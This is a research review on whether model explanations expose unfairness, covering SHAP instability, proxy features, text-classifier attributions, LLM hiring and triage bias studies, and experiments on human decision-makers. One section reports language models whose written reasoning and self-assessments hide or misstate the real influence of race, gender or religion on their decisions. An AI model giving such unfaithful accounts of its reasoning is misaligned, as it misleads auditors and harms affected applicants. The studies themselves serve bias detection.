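Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a rule for when to leave such a feature out of a model that gives it a constant weight. The rule depends on the feature's correlations with the recorded outcome and with the true outcome among people who are alike on the other inputs. If the two correlations have opposite signs, or the correlation with the true outcome is zero, dropping the feature improves predictions of the true outcome.

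Developers rarely observe the true outcome, such as whether someone reoffended. When researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a US county, they had real data on rearrests but had to simulate who had reoffended. In practice, developers have to assume how policing and crime are related, and no explanation of the model can confirm that assumption.

### When the protected attribute is not an input

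At the invented lender, SHAP correctly gives sex an attribution of zero, although women score 12 points lower on average.

A low attribution to a protected attribute does not guarantee demographic parity, although researchers have sometimes treated it as if it did. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reject this inference in both directions in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. A model that ignores sex can still produce unequal outcomes through proxy features, as the lender's does, and using sex can make a model's outcomes more equal.

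For example, suppose the lender found that career breaks made no difference to whether women repaid, and stopped deducting points for women's breaks. The women's average would rise from 67 to 72, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 7. But sex would now be an input with a nonzero attribution, so a check for direct bias would flag the new formula and pass the old one. The law may well forbid the new formula, even though it produces a smaller disparity.

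Deck and colleagues give a similar example from university admissions. Students with more money can pay for test preparation and retake a standardised test, so the same score may indicate different prospects in different groups. A model can allow for this only if it is given each student's group.

Explanations of single decisions also miss the disparity, which appears only when someone compares many applicants. A man with the same record as the woman who scored 62 would get the same score and the same explanation, so comparing their cases would show that the lender had treated them identically.

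Explanation software has not always helped with this comparison. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) examined four ways of explaining models trained on the COMPAS data: the built-in importance scores of a random forest, the coefficients of a logistic regression, LIME (which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case), and IBM's AI Explainability 360. All four identified influential inputs, but none had a feature for examining the effect of attributes the user had marked as sensitive, or for revealing problems in data preparation. The researchers checked only whether each feature existed, not how well it worked, and newer tools do more.

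Splitting the gap among the inputs solves this problem, but it requires knowing the protected attribute for at least a test sample. At the lender, income accounted for 8 points of the gap and career breaks for 4.

### When two features are interchangeable

That split is clear partly because the lender has only two inputs. Suppose it adds savings, and every applicant's savings are almost equal to their income. A formula with 2 × savings would then produce nearly the same scores as one with 2 × income, and training could produce either formula or a mixture of the two. The gap between men and women would stay at about 12 points, but SHAP would attribute 8 of those points to income in one model and to savings in another.

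Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem limits every ranking of features by importance. They define three properties that a user might want:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution to it is larger.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
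- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated and retraining can reverse their order of importance. The proof uses two models, one that relies more on income and another that relies more on savings. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, which relies more on savings, so it is not faithful to that model. Putting savings first would make the ranking unfaithful to the first model. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

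Such pairs of models are common because of how training works. Gradient boosting, one of the most widely used methods for tabular data, builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. If the first tree happens to use income, it captures most of the information that income and savings share, and later trees have less reason to use savings. A different random seed can give savings the head start. In an idealised version of this process:

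attribution to the leading feature ÷ attribution to the other = 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

For a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3. The imbalance was smaller in simulations, where the trees used the leading feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth.

Caraker and colleagues apply the result to fairness audits. Their audit theorem concerns a proxy for a protected attribute, such as postcode, and a feature that is not a proxy. It has two conditions: the features must be strongly correlated, and their average importance over many retrainings must be similar, relative to how much it varies between models. An auditor then trains one model and flags the proxy if it ranks higher:

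probability that the audit flags the proxy = ½ ± a small error

Two auditors who each train a model on the same data would disagree half the time.

The figure of one half strictly applies to interchangeable features. The paper's condition of similar importance also admits pairs whose average importance differs by more than one standard deviation, and for those its own formula predicts that fewer than 16% of models would reverse the usual order. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the measured reversal rate averaged only 18% for the pairs closest in importance and 23% for the next closest. Some individual pairs came close to one half, such as the perimeter and area measurements in a breast tumour dataset, which swapped places in 48% of comparisons.

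Different random seeds produce different models, and SHAP correctly shows what each one uses. A regulator who examines the model a bank has deployed therefore gets a valid answer about that model, although Caraker and colleagues write that the audit's conclusion depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute. The answer may not hold after the bank retrains the model, and it is weak evidence of what another bank would get from the same data.

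The instability can change the reason for refusing an applicant. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonuses, and trained 25 models on them. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which model an analyst consulted.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features appeared in the reverse of its usual order in more than a tenth of the models. Datasets with many features meet this threshold more easily because one pair is enough. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The researchers consider 68% a lower bound because 20 models can fail to reveal an unstable pair, but they give two different figures, 32% and 60%, for the chance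 of detecting one.

Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as credit history length did, so their order never changed. The other correlated pairs were also stable.

The proposed remedy is to train many models with different seeds, calculate the SHAP importance of each feature in each model, and average the results. The deployed model stays as it is. Features that are truly interchangeable end up with about the same average, and the analyst reports them as tied. To decide whether a difference is real, the analyst calculates:

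Z = average difference in importance ÷ (standard deviation of the difference ÷ √number of models)

If Z is below 1.96, the two features count as tied. In German credit data, a model's ranking of an applicant's job type against telephone ownership was unstable in 40% of cases. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to zero.

The researchers recommend at least 25 models, but some pairs need more. To keep the risk of a wrong order at 5%:

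models needed = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference ÷ average difference)²

If the average difference is a third of the standard deviation, about 25 models are needed. For the two tumour measurements, the number is about 120, and with 25 models the order was still wrong 30% of the time. In Taiwanese credit card data, one pair of monthly bill amounts still changed order 16% of the time after averaging over 25 models.

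Averaging partly gives up two of the three properties, because the ranking has ties and describes what the training process tends to produce, which may differ from the model that refused an applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept this and suggest that people debugging a particular model look at its own SHAP values, along with a warning about unstable pairs.

When a proxy is correlated with a legitimate feature, an auditor may also be unable to tell which one is responsible for a gap between groups. Adding up the attributions of all the features in a correlated set partly addresses this, because the total varies less than the individual attributions. For example, a lender could report that income and savings together account for 8 points of the gap. The total does not show how much each feature contributes, but when the two carry the same information about applicants, removing either one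 would change very little.

### When explanations are less accurate for some groups

Many explanation tools fit a simple model to a complex one. The match between the two, called fidelity, can be good on average but poor for a minority.

Suppose a lender's model deducts 20 points for a career break if the applicant works part time and 10 points otherwise. A simple explanation can give only one figure for all applicants. If a tenth of the people with career breaks work part time, the best single figure is the average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. This overstates the deduction by 1 point for full-time workers and understates it by 9 points for part-time workers. If most part-time workers are women, women more often get an inaccurate account of why the lender refused them. The explanation also omits the model's harshest rule, the 20-point deduction for part-time workers.

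Deck and colleagues cite Balagopalan and others, who argued in 2022 that such differences in fidelity are themselves a form of unfairness. A more recent survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard's *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that explanations are systematically less accurate for demographic minorities. Its only source for this is a 2020 paper, which is weak support for such a broad claim. Whether a particular tool has this problem depends on the model and the data, so a developer has to measure it.

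A developer who has the protected attribute can easily measure this by counting how often the simple model reaches the same decision as the real one in each group, then comparing the groups. If the match is worse for one group, the developer can fit a separate explanation for that group or use a glass-box model. Some of the error may also come from sampling. In one test, Caraker and colleagues kept a neural network fixed and recalculated its SHAP values with different random samples of 50 people as the baseline. This alone made 11% of feature pairs unstable, compared with 4% for samples of 200 people.

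Popoola and Sheppard also discuss cases where an explanation is accurate but the model itself reasons differently about different groups. Two people might both get a loan, while the model penalises one of them more for the same debts. They propose that explanations should satisfy this condition:

P(explanation | relevant facts = x, group a) = P(explanation | relevant facts = x, group b)

In other words, people who are alike in the relevant facts should get explanations with the same distribution, whichever group they belong to.

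The result depends on which facts count as relevant. If the invented lender regards both income and career breaks as relevant, its formula passes, because men and women with the same record always get the same explanation. If only income is relevant, the formula fails as long as women have more career breaks than men with the same income. The condition helps people state this disagreement precisely, but they still have to decide which facts are relevant.

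Explanations can also be less useful to one group even when they are equally accurate for both. At the lender, a refused applicant without a career break needs an income of 35 thousand to qualify, while one with a break needs 40 thousand. Women more often have career breaks, which they cannot undo, so they will more often face the higher target. Deck and colleagues describe research that measures such differences in the effort needed to reverse a decision, which ordinary fairness metrics do not capture. Popoola and Sheppard add that people may differ in how well they can understand an explanation and act on it, and that no existing metric measures this.

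### Which claims about explanations survive

Developers can also deliberately produce explanations that hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. An auditor who has the decisions and the applicants' protected attributes can still measure disparities between groups without using the developer's explanations.

Given these problems, it is worth asking what explanations contribute to fairness at all. Deck and colleagues searched for articles on the subject in September 2022, narrowed 1,003 records to 122, and followed citations to reach 175. They sorted the articles' statements into seven claims and collected objections to each. They do not grade the claims, but the objections are more damaging to some than to others:

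| Claimed benefit of explanations | Main objection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| They make AI fair in a general sense | A fully transparent model can be unfair | Very little until someone specifies the kind of fairness |
| They show whether a model is fair | A low attribution to a protected attribute does not imply equal outcomes | Evidence about direct bias |
| They identify the sources of unfairness | The analysis depends on a definition of fairness and often on causal assumptions | Useful leads for an investigation |
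| They help developers reduce unfairness | Proxies can remain, and ignoring real differences between groups can harm a minority | Possible repairs, which need testing |
| They help people judge fairness | They can mislead auditors and applicants | Some benefit, depending on the setting |
| They make people see a system as fairer | Revealing bias can make it seem less fair | An effect on opinion, not evidence of fairness |
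| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Misleading explanations can lead people to override correct recommendations | A possibility that needs trials |

The first claim is the weakest. Explanations are not necessary for checking group fairness, because anyone with the decisions and the protected attributes can compare approval rates. They are not sufficient either, since the hypothetical lender's formula fits on one line and still produces a 12-point gap.

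Some methods try to reduce bias by removing a protected attribute after an explanation has shown that the model uses it. Deck and colleagues warn that this can make matters worse when an input means different things in different groups. For example, hateful language varies with the group it targets, so a detector that ignores these differences may work well only for the most commonly targeted groups.

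People who defend explanations usually rely on the third claim. They accept that an explanation cannot certify a model as fair, but say this is not its main purpose. In their view, an auditor should first test outcomes for a disparity and then use explanations to find its causes. Deck and colleagues quote Zhou and others, who argued in 2020 that explanations help identify the variables behind unfair outcomes if the people using them understand the context.

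Testing outcomes first works well when attributes are omitted, because approval rates can reveal a lender's disparity and attributions can then show which inputs to investigate. It also limits the harm from unstable feature rankings, because the size of the disparity does not depend on how an analyst divides it between correlated features.

But an outcome test can miss problems that an explanation would reveal. In the simulation by SHAP's developers, two errors cancelled out, so an auditor who looked at explanations only after finding a disparity would have missed both. It therefore makes sense to examine attributions by group even when the overall result looks equal.

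The reply is weakest when the target is wrong, because the outcome test may use the same target. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias in the health-care algorithm because the hospital had medical records as well as bills, whereas a lender has no second record against which to check its refusals.

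## Explanations of text classifiers and language models

When a model takes income and career breaks as separate inputs, an auditor can test them one at a time, but any word in a résumé or an online comment may reveal a person's sex or race.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building models that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team eventually made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

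Reuters' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) made the bias public, relying on five people who spoke anonymously. They said that the models penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. The models gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. They were trained on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

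Amazon edited the models to treat the gendered terms neutrally, but they could still discriminate in other ways. An engineer might think to check "women's", but probably not "executed". The models also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

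### Attributing a score to words

Feature attribution also works on text, with each word as an input. Suppose a hiring model gives this invented biography a score of 60 out of 100: "She led the women's chess club and manages a sales team." The simplest method, occlusion, removes one word at a time and scores the text again:

attribution of a word = score with the word − score without it

| Word removed | Score without it | Attribution |
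|---|---|---|
| She | 62 | −2 |
| women's | 68 | −8 |
| led | 55 | +5 |
| manages | 53 | +7 |

The word "women's" lowers the applicant's score by 8 points. But removing it leaves "She", which also reveals her sex, so occlusion can understate the total effect of her sex. Replacing "She" with "He" and "women's" with "men's" might raise the score by 15 points, to 75.

Other methods use the model's internals. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each number changes. The software combines these gradients into one figure per word, for example by taking their mean or their L2 norm. For a word with only two numbers, whose gradients are 3 and −4, the mean is −0.5 and the L2 norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The mean lets opposite effects cancel out. The L2 norm avoids this but doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the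 output. Some people also use attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word when it processes the others.

### Testing word attributions on hate speech

Hate-speech detectors sometimes treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 variants of attribution methods could reveal this bias. Their main results are for BERT, an older text model they trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B, a small language model they only instructed to label comments as toxic or not. The comments mentioned race, gender or religion. They excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

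For each comment, they took the largest attribution to any identity word, such as "Black" or "Muslim", ignoring its sign. They compared this with a direct measure of bias:

individual unfairness = | probability of the predicted label − average probability of that label with other groups' words |

If a model assigns an 80% probability of being toxic to a comment about Black people, but 70% to the same comment about White people, the individual unfairness is 10 percentage points. For race, individual unfairness averaged 3.2 points for BERT and 2.6 for Qwen3-4B.

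A good method should give identity words large attributions in the comments where swapping the group matters most. These are the correlations between the two measures for race:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

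KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing random sets of words, did badly on both models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. This is convincing for BERT, but the correlation of 0.32 for Qwen3-4B is weak. Still, the L2 gradient worked well as a rough filter on Qwen3-4B. The half of predictions with the largest attributions had an average unfairness of 5.0 points, compared with 0.1 for the other half.

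Methods that did well on standard faithfulness tests were not necessarily better at finding bias. Those tests remove the words with the highest attributions and check how much the prediction changes. For BERT, the DecompX method did best on them, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. One likely reason is that faithfulness tests cover every word and remove words instead of swapping mentions of one group for another.

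A more basic objection to using attributions in this way is that anyone with a list of identity words can swap them and measure the unfairness directly. Attributions can help even when the list is incomplete, since using only five pronouns instead of 222 words per gender made little difference to the results, but swapping would probably work with a short list too.

The objection is strongest when a developer has to choose between models. The researchers ranked seven versions of BERT and four ways of prompting Qwen3-4B by their average attribution to identity words on one set of comments, then checked the rankings against individual unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler method of measuring unfairness on the same first set, which ranked the Qwen3-4B versions perfectly. Attributions also often take longer to calculate. They may rank models poorly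 because techniques for reducing bias also change a model's attributions, so the same figure can mean different things in two models.

Attributions were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on identity words:

training loss = prediction error + α × average attribution to identity words

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. In one test on BERT, the gap between the shares of toxic comments missed about Black people and about White people fell from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to balance accuracy against that gap. An established technique, adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped, also had mixed results. It cut BERT's individual unfairness for race from 3.2 points to 0.5 but widened the gap in missed toxic comments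 from 10.0 to 18.5.

Penalising attributions could also leave a model biased but make the bias harder to detect with the method that calculates them. When the researchers looked for bias in the penalised BERT models, occlusion and most L2 methods still worked, but attention was much less informative, especially if the penalty had used attention. A developer should therefore check the result with a different method, or by swapping words.

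In a small test with mixed results, six annotators read 48 comments about race that the models had labelled correctly. For each comment, they saw three explanations and rated how far the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and individual unfairness was 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.40 for attention and 0.34 for ordinary occlusion. It was only 0.12 for gradients multiplied by the input and combined with the L2 norm, although annotators found this method the easiest to interpret. Four of the six said that explanations without signs helped them more. The annotators never rated bias without seeing an explanation, so the test does not show how much the explanations improved their judgement.

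### When models write out their reasons

A language model can also be prompted to explain its output in words. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its labels, and it answered yes for 86 out of 4,000. Those 86 had an average unfairness of 0.07 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so its answers were misleading. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the same labels more accurately, but was still far less accurate than the L2 gradient.

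Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this reasoning can justify a biased answer without mentioning the bias. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example inspired by that work in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its reasons never mentioned gender. It preferred the younger woman for her problem-solving skills in one answer and the older woman for her experience in another.

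Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested newer models on real résumés from information technology, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed little or no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

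These gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that copied past discrimination. Removing phrases about diversity from the employer's description made little difference. An auditor who looked only for harm to Black or female applicants would have missed the effect.

Reading the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash would not have revealed their bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords in the settings where the models were biased, and also had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which has been trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name on the résumé reversed its decision in 63 cases, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race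 or gender in any of them.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for hidden biases. One language model reads some of the applications and suggests characteristics that might affect decisions. Another program writes two versions of each application that differ in one characteristic, and the model under test decides on both. The method reports a hidden bias if changing the characteristic reverses decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and the model cites the characteristic in no more than 30% of the reversed cases.

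The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 on hiring, loans and university admissions. The hidden gender and race effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 percentage points and again favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black people. The search also found effects that nobody had thought to test in these tasks. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points higher when the application's tone was formal.

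Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, the method counts a statement that race is irrelevant as a mention, and Grok's answers about loan applicants sometimes included such statements. Race can still affect a model's decision when its answer calls race irrelevant, so Arcuschin and colleagues may have filtered out some real biases in Grok.

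### Why changing the input is better evidence

A model's written reason for a decision is another output of the model, and may be a plausible justification rather than a description of how the model reached the decision. Changing one detail of an application, like changing one column in tabular data, tests the decision itself. If the model consistently makes different decisions about applications that differ only in that detail, the detail must have affected them, regardless of the written reasons.

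Swapping words in a comment and comparing the final answers also works for models that reason before answering, where word attribution is less useful. Wang and colleagues left out these models because the attributions went mostly to the models' own intermediate steps, not to the words of the comment.

But the test needs enough repetitions, because language models can give different answers to the same question. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs, then compared shortlists of the five best applicants in each group. Running the same CVs again replaced about 30% of Luna's shortlist and 18% of Sol's. Adding a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin replaced 25 to 50% of Luna's and 4 to 15% of Sol's. These additions had no statistically significant average effect on either model's scores or ranks. In a single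 run, random changes could easily have looked like discrimination, and this much noise could also hide a small bias.

When swapping a person's gender changes a model's output, the direction of the changes helps to distinguish bias from random variation. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) swapped the gender and first name of emergency patients in about 9,300 case descriptions. The urgency rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron's changes went almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male version, which is much stronger evidence of bias against women than Nemotron's nearly even split.

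The auditor also has to know exactly what changed between versions of a text. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral to estimate salaries. The male versions received estimates 1.0 to 2.8% higher. However, besides name, title and pronouns, the versions differed in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. The models' written recommendations also used warmer language about women, but mostly because they repeated the descriptions the researchers had added.

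Removing names does not remove every clue, as Isley and colleagues found with gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore that had no names but listed languages, hobbies, activities and voluntary work. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and gender from the hobbies and activities. They tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Some of these details, such as membership of a robotics club, may be relevant to a job, but four models also selected the Chinese-associated versions most often when only the listed language differed.

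Karvonen and Marks similarly found that models favoured applicants who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges over those from comparable, mostly White ones. Because a college can indicate more than race, they also compared the models' internal activity on texts about Black and White people and on texts about men and women, then shifted it to the midpoint between each pair. This reduced the college effect to below 2.5 points, which suggests that the models were responding largely to race. The test requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could run it only on open models.

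### What written reasons can add

Asking a model for reasons can make its decisions more or less biased. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10%. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale slightly increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some models improved. In emergency triage, step-by-step reasoning made four of five models more sensitive to the patient's gender.

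The reasons a language model writes for its decisions are more useful as leads than as proof. Grok's reasoning described an applicant called Shanice as probably from an under-represented minority. This shows that the name conveyed race to the model. It doesn't prove that race affected the decision, but an auditor can test whether it did. Comparing the reasons for two versions of the same application can also reveal that a model applied different standards, as when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same debts differently.

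An auditor can also test explanations that cite ordinary reasons. If a model's explanation for rejecting an applicant is a lack of management experience, the auditor can add that experience to the résumé and run the model again. If the model still rejects the applicant, the stated reason doesn't fully explain the decision, and the applicant needs a better explanation.

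## What people notice and decide when shown explanations

An auditor can run a model repeatedly with different inputs, but a loan officer usually sees one application at a time. The officer gets the model's recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and decides whether to follow or override it. Supporters of explanations hope they help the officer notice and correct bias.

That hope combines three outcomes, each of which can happen without the others: the officer judges the model unfair, identifies the group it disadvantages, and makes fairer decisions than the model would alone. At the invented lender, one officer might see that a career break cost an applicant points and call this unfair, without realising that most of the people affected are women. Another might realise this and still refuse the applicant because her score is below 70.

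Researchers have measured all three outcomes, mainly in online experiments with members of the public.

### Judging whether a prediction is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked people only for their opinion of a model. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, using race, age, the seriousness of the charge, previous convictions and juvenile convictions. They then recruited 160 crowdworkers in the US, who each judged six predictions. For each defendant, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated how fairly the software had made it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

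| Style | What the participant saw | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the weight of each feature | Global |
| Demographic | For each feature value, the share of people in the training data with the predicted outcome | Global |
| Sensitivity | Changes to a feature that would reverse the prediction | Local |
| Case-based | The share of people with identical records who had the predicted outcome | Local |

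The experiment included two fairness problems, one affecting the whole model and the other affecting particular defendants. For the first, half the participants saw predictions from a model that was trained on the original data and raised the predicted risk of African American defendants. The other half saw predictions from a model trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce this bias. For the second, in two of each participant's six cases, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

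Participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and the race-dependent cases as less fair than the others. The local styles were better at exposing the race-dependent cases. Ratings of these cases and the rest differed significantly more with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations. Case-based explanations also produced a larger difference than influence explanations, but this result was only marginally significant. No style was clearly best at exposing the problem with the whole model.

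The two local styles probably worked for different reasons. Participants who saw a sensitivity explanation read that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction, so they had little left to detect. Case-based explanations did not single out race. But the model's confidence was never above 54% in the race-dependent cases, so participants often read that barely half of the people with identical records had reoffended. One participant objected that the software had compared the defendant with only 22 others. A low rating given for this reason shows doubt about weak evidence, and the participant may not have thought about race at all.

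People's existing views also mattered. About a third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race when predicting crime. These participants did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and sensitivity explanations did not lower their ratings. This pattern became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' views to the analysis, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, an organisation that asks people to rate a model's fairness is partly measuring their existing views on using race.

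### When gender is visible and when it is hidden

The decision-maker's choices matter more to applicants than opinions about the model. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) measured both in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, and compared direct with indirect bias.

The researchers took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender. To imitate biased records, they arranged the data so that 60% of men but only 40% of women had repaid on time. They also gave each borrower a university, which could serve as a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. One model used gender as an input and another used the university.

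The analysis covered 350 people in the US. Each saw ten loan applications with the model's predictions and said whether each applicant would repay on time or late. The profiles showed either gender or university, never both. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Next, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the men's rate, and that this broke the 80% rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones women mostly attended. All participants then judged ten more applications.

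In each round of ten applicants, the model approved two of the five women and three of the five men. Parity is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, so it can exceed 1. A participant who always agreed with the model would have a parity of 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Approving one more woman would raise this to 1.

The table gives the average effect of each change, with an asterisk if it was statistically significant:

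| Change | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Parity | Women's approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding explanations** | | | |
| Gender shown | −0.89* | −0.13* | −13* |
| University shown | +0.11 | −0.10* | −7* |
| **Disclosing the bias, no explanations** | | | |
| Gender shown | −0.29 | +0.09 | +6 |
| University shown | −0.21 | +0.04 | +3 |
| University shown, women's colleges identified | −0.42* | +0.06 | +8 |
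| **Disclosing the bias, with explanations** | | | |
| Gender shown | −0.01 | +0.09 | +8* |
| University shown | −0.43* | +0.10* | +7* |
| University shown, women's colleges identified | −0.66* | +0.16* | +10* |

Explanations helped people notice direct bias. Participants rated the model as much less fair when the chart showed that gender had affected the prediction, but their ratings did not change significantly when it showed that the university had affected it.

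In both cases, however, explanations made participants' decisions less fair. When gender was shown, women's approval rate fell by 13 percentage points, while men's did not change significantly. So the explanations made people more critical of the model but also more likely to agree with its refusals of women.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction. Participants' written reasons support this for universities. Without explanations, they relied on their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, and that a mixed university was a good one. The researchers had chosen liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so these participants apparently based their opinion of the college on the model's penalty. An officer at the invented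 lender could likewise see the deduction for career breaks and wrongly conclude that people who take them are unreliable.

Explanations also raised participants' measured accuracy, by 4 percentage points with gender shown and 2 with university shown. The researchers calculated accuracy from the altered records, in which women repaid less often by design, so participants who agreed more with the bias scored higher.

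Disclosure had more effect on indirect bias. Among people who saw universities and explanations, learning about the disparity and the women's colleges raised parity by 0.16. Without explanations, the same information raised it by 0.06, which was not significant. Goyal and colleagues conclude that disclosures alone are not enough. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the group without explanations was smaller and the difference between the two effects, 0.10, is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The study also had no group that judged a second set of applications without any disclosure, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

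Disclosure mostly offset the harm explanations had done. People who received both explanations and disclosure made decisions with about the same parity as people who received neither, with differences between −0.03 and +0.03. They were more aware of the bias but did not make significantly fairer decisions. One participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to." Others could not remember which colleges were for women.

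The study may understate how many people resisted the model. The researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the prediction. After learning about the women's colleges, many participants acknowledged the bias and then chose "neutral".

The harm from explanations may also last. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin, in which explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see its predictions.

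### More overrides, but no better judgement

Explanations that make people suspicious of a biased model might help if they trust it too much. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested what people do when they are suspicious.

In one study, 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. A model recommended an answer for every biography and was right about eight and wrong about six. Every error followed a gender stereotype. The model labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

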